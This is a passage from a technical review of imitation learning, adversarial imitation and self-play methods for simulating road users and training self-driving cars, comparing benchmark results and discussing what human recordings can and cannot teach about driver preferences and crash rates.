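| PS-GAIL + Wasserstein gradient penalty | 0.7723 | 0.9538 |
| PS-GAIL + best of three gradient penalties | 0.7776 | 0.9704 |
| DecompGAIL without the map score | 0.7801 | 0.9794 |
| DecompGAIL without the neighbor scores | 0.7772 | 0.9573 |
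| DecompGAIL, all neighbors weighted equally | 0.7819 | 0.9635 |
| DecompGAIL without the social reward | 0.7871 | 0.9788 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7889 | 0.9837 |

PS-GAIL made the cloned policy worse, even with a gradient penalty like the one Bhattacharyya and colleagues used in 2018. Penalties helped PS-GAIL but reduced DecompGAIL's realism. Guo and colleagues explain that a penalty forces the discriminator's scores to change gradually, even though moving two cars 10 cm closer can turn acceptable driving into a collision.

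DecompGAIL performed worse than the cloned policy it started from when it lacked any one of the map score, the neighbor scores or the distance weights. Adversarial fine-tuning can therefore easily make a policy worse, and removing distant interactions is not enough by itself.

The results are consistent with the diagnosis but don't rule out another explanation. DecompGAIL's discriminator has fewer inputs and simpler connections than PS-GAIL's, so DecompGAIL may do better simply because its discriminator is less able to overpower the policy. PS-GAIL's improvement with gradient penalties, which weaken a discriminator in a general way, suggests the same. A direct test of the diagnosis would take rollouts in which the ego vehicle drives well, add a collision between two distant neighbors, and measure how far the ego vehicle's score falls.

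The diagnosis may also apply less to the original PS-GAIL. Its 2018 discriminator received only the distances and speeds of neighboring vehicles along a few beams, so it would have had trouble detecting a collision between two of them. PS-GAIL's instability may have had other causes, such as the constant change in how the neighboring vehicles drove.

### Results on the test set

The table compares DecompGAIL with four other versions of SMART on the 2025 test set. The last column gives the smallest average distance from the recorded path among the 32 rollouts. Lower is better, and this distance isn't part of the realism score.

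| Model | Realism | Motion | Interaction | Map | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-tiny (cloned) | 0.7814 | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 | 1.3931 |
| SMART-tiny, closed-loop supervised | 0.7846 | 0.4931 | 0.8106 | 0.9177 | 1.3065 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 0.4927 | 0.8129 | 0.9183 | 1.3252 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.4944 | 0.8110 | 0.9201 | 1.2885 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 0.4919 | 0.8152 | 0.9176 | 1.4209 |

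The closed-loop supervised version lets the model drive during training but keeps it near the recording. At each step it picks, from the model's most likely next movements, the one that ends closest to where the recorded driver went. Guo and colleagues object that the model therefore never encounters the situations it would reach by driving freely.

SMART-R1 fine-tunes the cloned model with reinforcement learning, following the training method of the R1 language model. RLFTSim also uses reinforcement learning, and its reward is the realism score used to rank these models. DecompGAIL learned its reward from recordings and still did about as well as a model trained directly on that score.

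The supervised version improved on cloning by 0.0032, compared with 0.0050 for DecompGAIL. As in the highway merges, training on rollouts brought most of the improvement and the discriminator a smaller part. DecompGAIL's lead over the supervised version in the city scenes comes entirely from the interaction metrics. It does slightly worse on the motion metrics and equally well on the map metrics, so the discriminator seems to have helped mainly with how road users interact.

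DecompGAIL has a worse distance error than the cloned model, while the three other fine-tuned models improved on it. Guo and colleagues explain that their method matches distributions and doesn't try to follow the recorded path. Its 32 rollouts may also be less varied. The distance error counts only the best rollout, so a model that tries a left turn, a right turn and going straight is more likely to come close to the recorded path in one of them. Adversarial training tends to favor common behavior, so the fine-tuning may have removed some rarer choices. Some variety remains, since the paper shows a simulated car turning where the recorded one went straight, but the paper doesn't measure how much.

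### How much the small gaps show

DecompGAIL leads SMART-R1 by 0.0006, too little to say that one is better. Guo and colleagues report one score per model, without the spread over repeated training runs. The choice of scenes matters little with nearly 45,000 test scenes, but a second training run could easily change the order. In their validation tests, replacing the distance weights in the social reward with a plain average changed the score by 0.0007.

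Weights of 0.2 for motion, 0.45 for interaction and 0.35 for the map reproduce all but one of the totals in the paper's two main tables to within rounding. The cloned policy's validation scores combine to 0.7831, but the paper gives 0.7836, so the arithmetic behind the published scores is uncertain at this level.

The gain over cloning is more convincing. It was 0.0050 on the test set and 0.0053 in validation, so it didn't depend on one set of scenes. Collision likelihood, one part of the total score, improved more, rising from 0.9667 to 0.9837 in validation and about halving its distance from a perfect score. If recorded road users never collided, the average simulated road user would have gone from colliding in roughly 3.3% of its rollouts to 1.6%. That is a real improvement for a simulator, though 1.6% in eight seconds is still far above the human rate.

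Montali and colleagues warn against making fewer collisions the only goal. Real drivers get distracted, and a model that learns to avoid every close call leaves out the situations a safety test most needs. Their dataset has few such situations, so a high score is weak evidence that a model crashes realistically.

Waymo didn't hold a formal challenge in 2026, but according to Waymo's *Challenges*, researchers can still submit to the leaderboards. Scores have changed very little since 2025, though the evidence comes from third-party trackers, which are a weaker source than the official table. Wizwand's *Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* listed a best test score of 78.65 out of 100 in June 2026, practically the same as DecompGAIL's 0.7864. In April, Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025* had SMART-R1 first, with 11 of its 14 entries within half a point of each other.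 DecompGAIL was not listed, but its score would have ranked first. The models may be close to the highest score the benchmark allows, or they may share a weakness that none of the fine-tuning methods addresses. Scoring the recordings themselves under the 2025 rules, as Montali and colleagues did for the 2023 version, would show how much scores could still improve.

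## Whether imitation can stand in for what drivers value

Drivers balance speed against comfort, danger and the patience of the people behind them, and nobody knows how to write that balance as a formula. Imitation could avoid the need for one, because a policy that copies people closely enough should inherit their balance. This can be proved in two lines for a perfect copy, but real copies are imperfect, recordings are short, and people don't always drive well.

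### The guarantee for a perfect copy

Let c(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in situation s. It can combine lost time, discomfort and danger in any proportions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues write a policy's expected cost as a sum over its occupancy distribution ρ. Leaving out a constant factor, the argument is:

expected cost of the policy = Σ ρ_policy(s, a) × c(s, a)

if ρ_policy = ρ_human, this equals Σ ρ_human(s, a) × c(s, a) = expected cost of the human drivers

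The argument works for any cost function c, so nobody has to know the true one. Suppose drivers follow at a two-second gap 90% of the time, at a cost of 1 per step, and at a half-second gap the other 10%, at a cost of 5. Their average cost is 1.4, and so is that of a policy that uses the two gaps in the same proportions. If the cost at half a second is really 50, both averages rise to 5.9.

Apprenticeship learning, an older approach, requires only that the policy do no worse than the human on every cost function in a chosen class. The algorithm finds the cost function in that class on which the policy compares worst with the human, then improves the policy on it. This works if the drivers' true cost function belongs to the class, which usually contains only weighted sums of a few hand-picked features. If the features are speed and lane position, a policy can meet the requirement and still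 tailgate. GAIL replaces the cost function with a neural network, which removes most of the restriction to a small class. Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose GAIL partly because they saw no grounds for assuming that such a class could capture what drivers care about.

The guarantee does not cover costs that depend on successive actions, such as the jerk from the 2017 policy's oscillating steering, unless the situation s includes the previous action.

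The theorem also applies a single cost function to all drivers. Suppose half of all drivers want a gap of 0.8 seconds, the other half want 2.4 seconds, and each incurs a cost of 1 whenever the gap is wrong. On the real road, all drivers keep the gap they want and incur no cost. A shared policy that makes every car spend half of its time at each gap matches the overall human occupancy, but each simulated car then has the wrong gap half of the time for the driver it replaces. The theorem still holds because, under either group's cost function, the human drivers as a whole also have the wrong gap half of the time. Matching overall occupancy therefore does not preserve the link between drivers and their own preferences.

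In practice, imitation is also only approximate. If the two occupancy distributions disagree on a share δ of the probability, and costs run from 0 to c_max, the average costs can differ by as much as δ × c_max. Suppose an ordinary step costs at most 1 and a step in a crash costs a million. A mismatch on one step in 100,000 can then add 10 to the average, more than ten times what all the ordinary driving contributes. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare, high-cost events.

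### How little a crash-free recording rules out

The recordings contain almost no information about crashes. If drivers crash at a true rate of λ per mile, the chance that they cover d miles without crashing is e^(−λd), which falls to 5% when λd is about 3. A crash-free recording of d miles therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/d.

For NGSIM, d is small. A nearly full freeway lane carries roughly 2,000 vehicles an hour. At that rate, all six lanes at each site would have carried 9,000 vehicles in 45 minutes, and the vehicles at both sites would have covered about 6,400 miles in total. This overestimates the distance, because congestion reduces the flow. If none of the vehicles crashed, the data rule out only rates above one crash per 2,100 miles. The Michigan crash records that Liu, Wang and colleagues used give three crashes per million miles, or one per 333,000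 miles. A crash-free NGSIM is therefore compatible with drivers who crash about 150 times as often as people in Michigan.

Lowering the upper bound on the crash rate to the Michigan rate would take a million crash-free miles. Drivers who crash at the Michigan rate would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a crash, so a recording long enough to be informative would almost certainly contain crashes. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* used 100,000 miles of city driving. Even if those miles were crash-free, the bound would still be ten times the Michigan rate.

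The absence of collisions from the recordings matters less for the policy's own crashes, because a discriminator can learn to score collisions low. But the recordings don't show how often people get into trouble or how they get out of it. A simulated driver that crashed once every 10,000 miles, more than 30 times the Michigan rate, would cover NGSIM's whole distance without a crash about half of the time. Police records can supply the crash rate, as they did for NeuralNDE, but they don't show how drivers were behaving in the seconds before a crash.

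### What the discriminator learns about drivers

GAIL trains its policy on a learned reward but does not recover the drivers' own reward function. For this reason, the 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* doesn't fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to infer a reward from behavior.

If GAIL training succeeds completely, the discriminator returns 0.5 for everything. A smooth merge and a dangerous one get the same score, as long as the policy performs each as often as people do. Before that point, the score ranks actions, but the ranking depends on the current policy. Suppose people spend 20% of their time following at a one-second gap. If an early policy does this 5% of the time, the ideal discriminator scores that gap 0.8. If a later policy overshoots to 40%, the score falls to 0.33, even though drivers value the gap the same as before.

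The Wasserstein discriminator in PS-GAIL has the same problem, although its output does not settle at 0.5. Once the simulated and human driving distributions match, the objective is zero for every possible scoring, so the data give no reason to prefer one scoring over another.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) changes the form of the discriminator so that something useful survives:

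D(s, a) = e^f(s, a) / (e^f(s, a) + π(a | s))

AIRL's discriminator is D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s)), where the network learns f and π(a | s) is the current policy's probability of taking action a in situation s. At the end of training D is 0.5 everywhere, so e^f equals π, which by then is the human policy. If people in some situation keep their lane with probability 0.9 and change lanes with probability 0.1, f is −0.11 for keeping the lane and −2.3 for changing lanes, so it is still higher for the more common action. AIRL then tries to split f into a reward for the situation and a term for how promising the next situation is. The reward should carry over to other places, while the second term depends on the road and traffic in the recordings.

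Reading f as a preference assumes that people choose an action more often the more they like it. A common bad habit therefore gets a high score, and so does an action that drivers take only because a truck blocks the alternative.

Even with that assumption, many reward functions explain the same behavior, as Rahmani and colleagues point out. A driver who keeps a two-second gap may be afraid of a collision, saving fuel or in no hurry. These motives produce the same driving on a dry road, but only fear of a collision would lead the driver to leave a longer gap on ice. One common remedy, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, picks the reward function that makes the recordings most likely while assuming as little else as possible. This narrows the choice to one reward function but adds no information about how the driver would behave on ice.

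There is little evidence from driving. Rahmani and colleagues describe two applications of AIRL to highways. Wang and colleagues added hand-written rewards to keep the training stable, and Sackmann and colleagues recovered interpretable rewards for several driving styles. Rahmani and colleagues also warn that recovered rewards may not transfer to other road shapes or traffic densities, although transfer was the reason for recovering them. Canevaro and colleagues got a poor result from AIRL in city traffic, but that result concerns the policy it trained, not the reward. To test the reward, researchers could freeze it after training on one road, use it to train a new simulated driver on another, and compare that driver with people there.

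### Human-like driving and good driving

Human drivers speed, tailgate and look at their phones. A traffic simulator should reproduce these behaviors as often as they happen, because a self-driving car will have to cope with them, but the car itself should do none of them. The occupancy guarantee is therefore attractive for the simulator and much less so for the car, since a policy that matches human driving also reproduces its faults.

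A car that brakes sharply for every plastic bag will look safe in a simulator without tailgaters, because everyone behind has room to stop, but on a real road a tailgater will hit it. RAIL's penalty on hard braking would make sense for a car that carries passengers, but it can make simulated drivers too gentle.

Imitating only good drivers can produce good driving to a degree, but someone has to decide which drivers are good, and that judgment amounts to the formula for good driving that imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

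### The designer's preferences in a written reward

Researchers make such judgments explicit when they write penalties by hand. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that the relative sizes of RAIL's penalties "indicate the preferences of the designer". They chose to count a step of hard braking as half as bad as a step in a collision, and did not fit that ratio to what drivers do or what passengers say they want.

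Preferences can also enter a reward by accident. In 2022 Waymo trained a policy on both human driving and a simple safety reward. The car loses reward in proportion to how far it intrudes into a one-meter margin around other vehicles, up to 1 point per step when it touches one. A second penalty starts a meter inside the road edge and rises to 1 point at the edge and 2 points a meter beyond it. A car a meter off the road therefore loses twice as much per step as a car in a collision. This difference probably comes more from where the formula caps each penalty than from anyone's view of which is worse.

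The policy, called BC-SAC, combines behavioral cloning with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Waymo compared it with behavioral cloning alone, with SAC alone and with MGAIL, the adversarial method that trains through a differentiable simulator. All four trained on the 10% of scenes that a classifier had rated most likely to end in a collision or near-miss. A failure is a ten-second scene in which the car hits something or leaves the road. Progress is the distance the car drives along the route, relative to the recorded driver's distance.

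| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

BC-SAC cut failures in the hardest scenes by 38% compared with MGAIL, the result Waymo emphasizes. On the full test set, however, MGAIL failed slightly less often and drove farther. The reward covers only danger, so it doesn't encourage the car to make progress. SAC alone covered 71% of the distance human drivers did. Adding imitation recovered much of the shortfall, but BC-SAC still drove 12% less far than the drivers it imitated.

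BC-SAC's slower driving may also account for some of its failures. Waymo sorted 40 failures of each policy by cause, all from hard scenes. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, a replayed vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where the recorded driver had been. Reactive traffic would therefore probably have favored BC-SAC more than replay did. MGAIL had 16 sideswipes to BC-SAC's 8, which fits Waymo's explanation that a pure imitator gets no explicit penalty for a slight touch during otherwise realistic driving.

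The comparison supports combining imitation with a written reward. The policy learned from the recordings how people drive in ordinary traffic, and the reward helped in scenes where the recordings offered few examples. But Waymo still had to choose how much weight to give each. A small bonus for progress made the car drive much farther with little loss of safety, while a large one made its driving worse.

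### Driving without any human example

Self-play takes the opposite approach and uses no recordings of human driving. One policy drives all the vehicles and learns among copies of itself, as in PS-GAIL, but the reward comes from a formula instead of a discriminator. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driver this way at Apple, in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. This cost less than $8,000, at under $5 per million km.

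Up to 150 road users share each simulated world, and each has to reach a series of goals. The reward goes up for reaching goals and for driving centered in the lane and aligned with it, and goes down for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration or jerk. Each road user receives its own random weights for these terms as an input, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against traffic. Road users can't observe each other's weights, so the policy has to handle all of these types.

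Varying the weights lets self-play drivers keep different styles, unlike PS-GAIL drivers. However, the researchers choose the ranges of the weights, and the resulting mix of drivers is not fitted to the mix on a real road.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three public benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best earlier result on each, including those of policies built for that benchmark. On Waymax, which starts from Waymo's recorded scenes, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of these collisions. They attributed 56% to unavoidable behavior by the rule-based cars, such as swerving into the policy's car, and another 42% to scenes that started with the policy's car already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian. In long simulated drives among copies of itself, the policy went more than 3 million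 km between incidents, almost six times the distance between crashes in the Michigan records. This isn't evidence that it drives more safely than humans, because the copies behaved as it had learned to expect.

The Waymax results also show that a policy can drive well without driving like a human. According to figures collected in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), Gigaflow's policy scored 99.16% on a combined measure defined by its developers, compared with at most 99.07% for a replay of the recorded human driver. Yet the policy was on average 5.87 m from the human's recorded position, and it made 146% as much progress along the route. Some of that distance could reflect choices a human might equally have made, but the extra progress looks like a real difference in style. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also describe the policy as realistic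 by Montali and colleagues' measure, but a combined score of that kind can be good even if a driver consistently goes faster than people do.

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They used a map of the city for training, and their better policy trained on 57 years of simulated driving with a network a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. On the main benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, it scored 29 out of 100, against Gigaflow's 93. Much of that gap may come from scale, and some from differences between their simulator and CARLA. But several of their system's failures trace back to what the reward left out.

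- In 16% of the red-light violations they inspected, the car bypassed the light by using the oncoming lane. The penalty applied only to crossing a line painted across the car's own lane.
- They gave no reward for yielding at stop lines. In 63 test scenes, two cars approached a junction on a collision course, one of them from a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the one on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in a single scene.
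- The car stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of cases.

At the junction, the cars had learned to avoid each other in a way that worked perfectly among copies of themselves, but a person on the main road would have expected the other car to wait. Yielding rules like this are conventions that safety alone doesn't determine, like which side of the road to drive on. Conventions are among the things imitation captures best, because recorded traffic contains thousands of examples of people following them. Writing them into a reward can be hard, and Sisask and colleagues had no general algorithm for deciding whether a car had yielded. They suggest combining self-play with human data as one remedy.

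### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) combined self-play with a small amount of human data in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They argue that pure self-play can settle on "alien" conventions that don't work with people. They also dispute Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' description of Gigaflow's reward as minimalistic, counting nine individually tuned terms.

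One self-play method uses a reward of +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Because a reward this sparse would allow a car to arrive in reverse, the method first clones a small policy from recorded driving and freezes it. During self-play, the new policy receives a penalty that grows with the difference between its action probabilities and the frozen policy's in the situations it reaches. Like the expert in DAgger, the frozen policy indicates how to act in every new situation, but it may be wrong in unfamiliar ones.

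They tested the result by putting the policy in one car among replayed recordings. At-fault collisions are those that the tested car caused.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Off the road | Reached the goal without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with cloned policy | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with cloned policy | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

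Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. SMART, the cloned Transformer that DecompGAIL started from, was trained on the full Waymo data, about 52 days of driving, with closed-loop fine-tuning. It caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. So a small amount of human data combined with a lot of simulation worked better than a large amount of human data for fitting in with recorded traffic.

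The table also shows a drawback missing from the headline result. With 30 minutes of human data, the car left the road more than twice as often as with none, possibly because the cloned policy was trained on very little driving near road edges. The share of drives without incident hardly changed, and it improved only slightly with 30 hours of data, so the human data mainly changed the kind of failure. That change is still useful, since a collision with another road user is usually worse than a wheel over the road edge.

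The researchers took their human data only from the car that made each recording, because its recorded path is usually the most accurate. That makes sense for training a car to drive, but a traffic simulator would also need data from the speeders and tailgaters around it.

*SPACeR* (2025) earlier used a large imitation model in a similar role, to reward human-like driving during self-play, and it names divergence from human behavior as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. *TerraZero* (2026), which favors pure self-play, objects that penalties of this kind tie a policy to the recorded drivers and keep it from exploring beyond them. *SHRED* (2026) also trains without recordings, simulating cars, cyclists and pedestrians together and giving each type its own rewards and ways of moving.

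How serious the objection is depends on what the policy is for. A simulator's whole purpose is to stay close to recorded drivers, so going beyond them is an error. For a self-driving car, staying close to human driving could rule out maneuvers that are safer than anything people do, but it also keeps the car predictable to the people around it. The tests so far can't be used to compare these two effects, because the replayed drivers in them never react. They can't be confused by a car that gives way at the wrong moment, which is the harm the human data is supposed to prevent.
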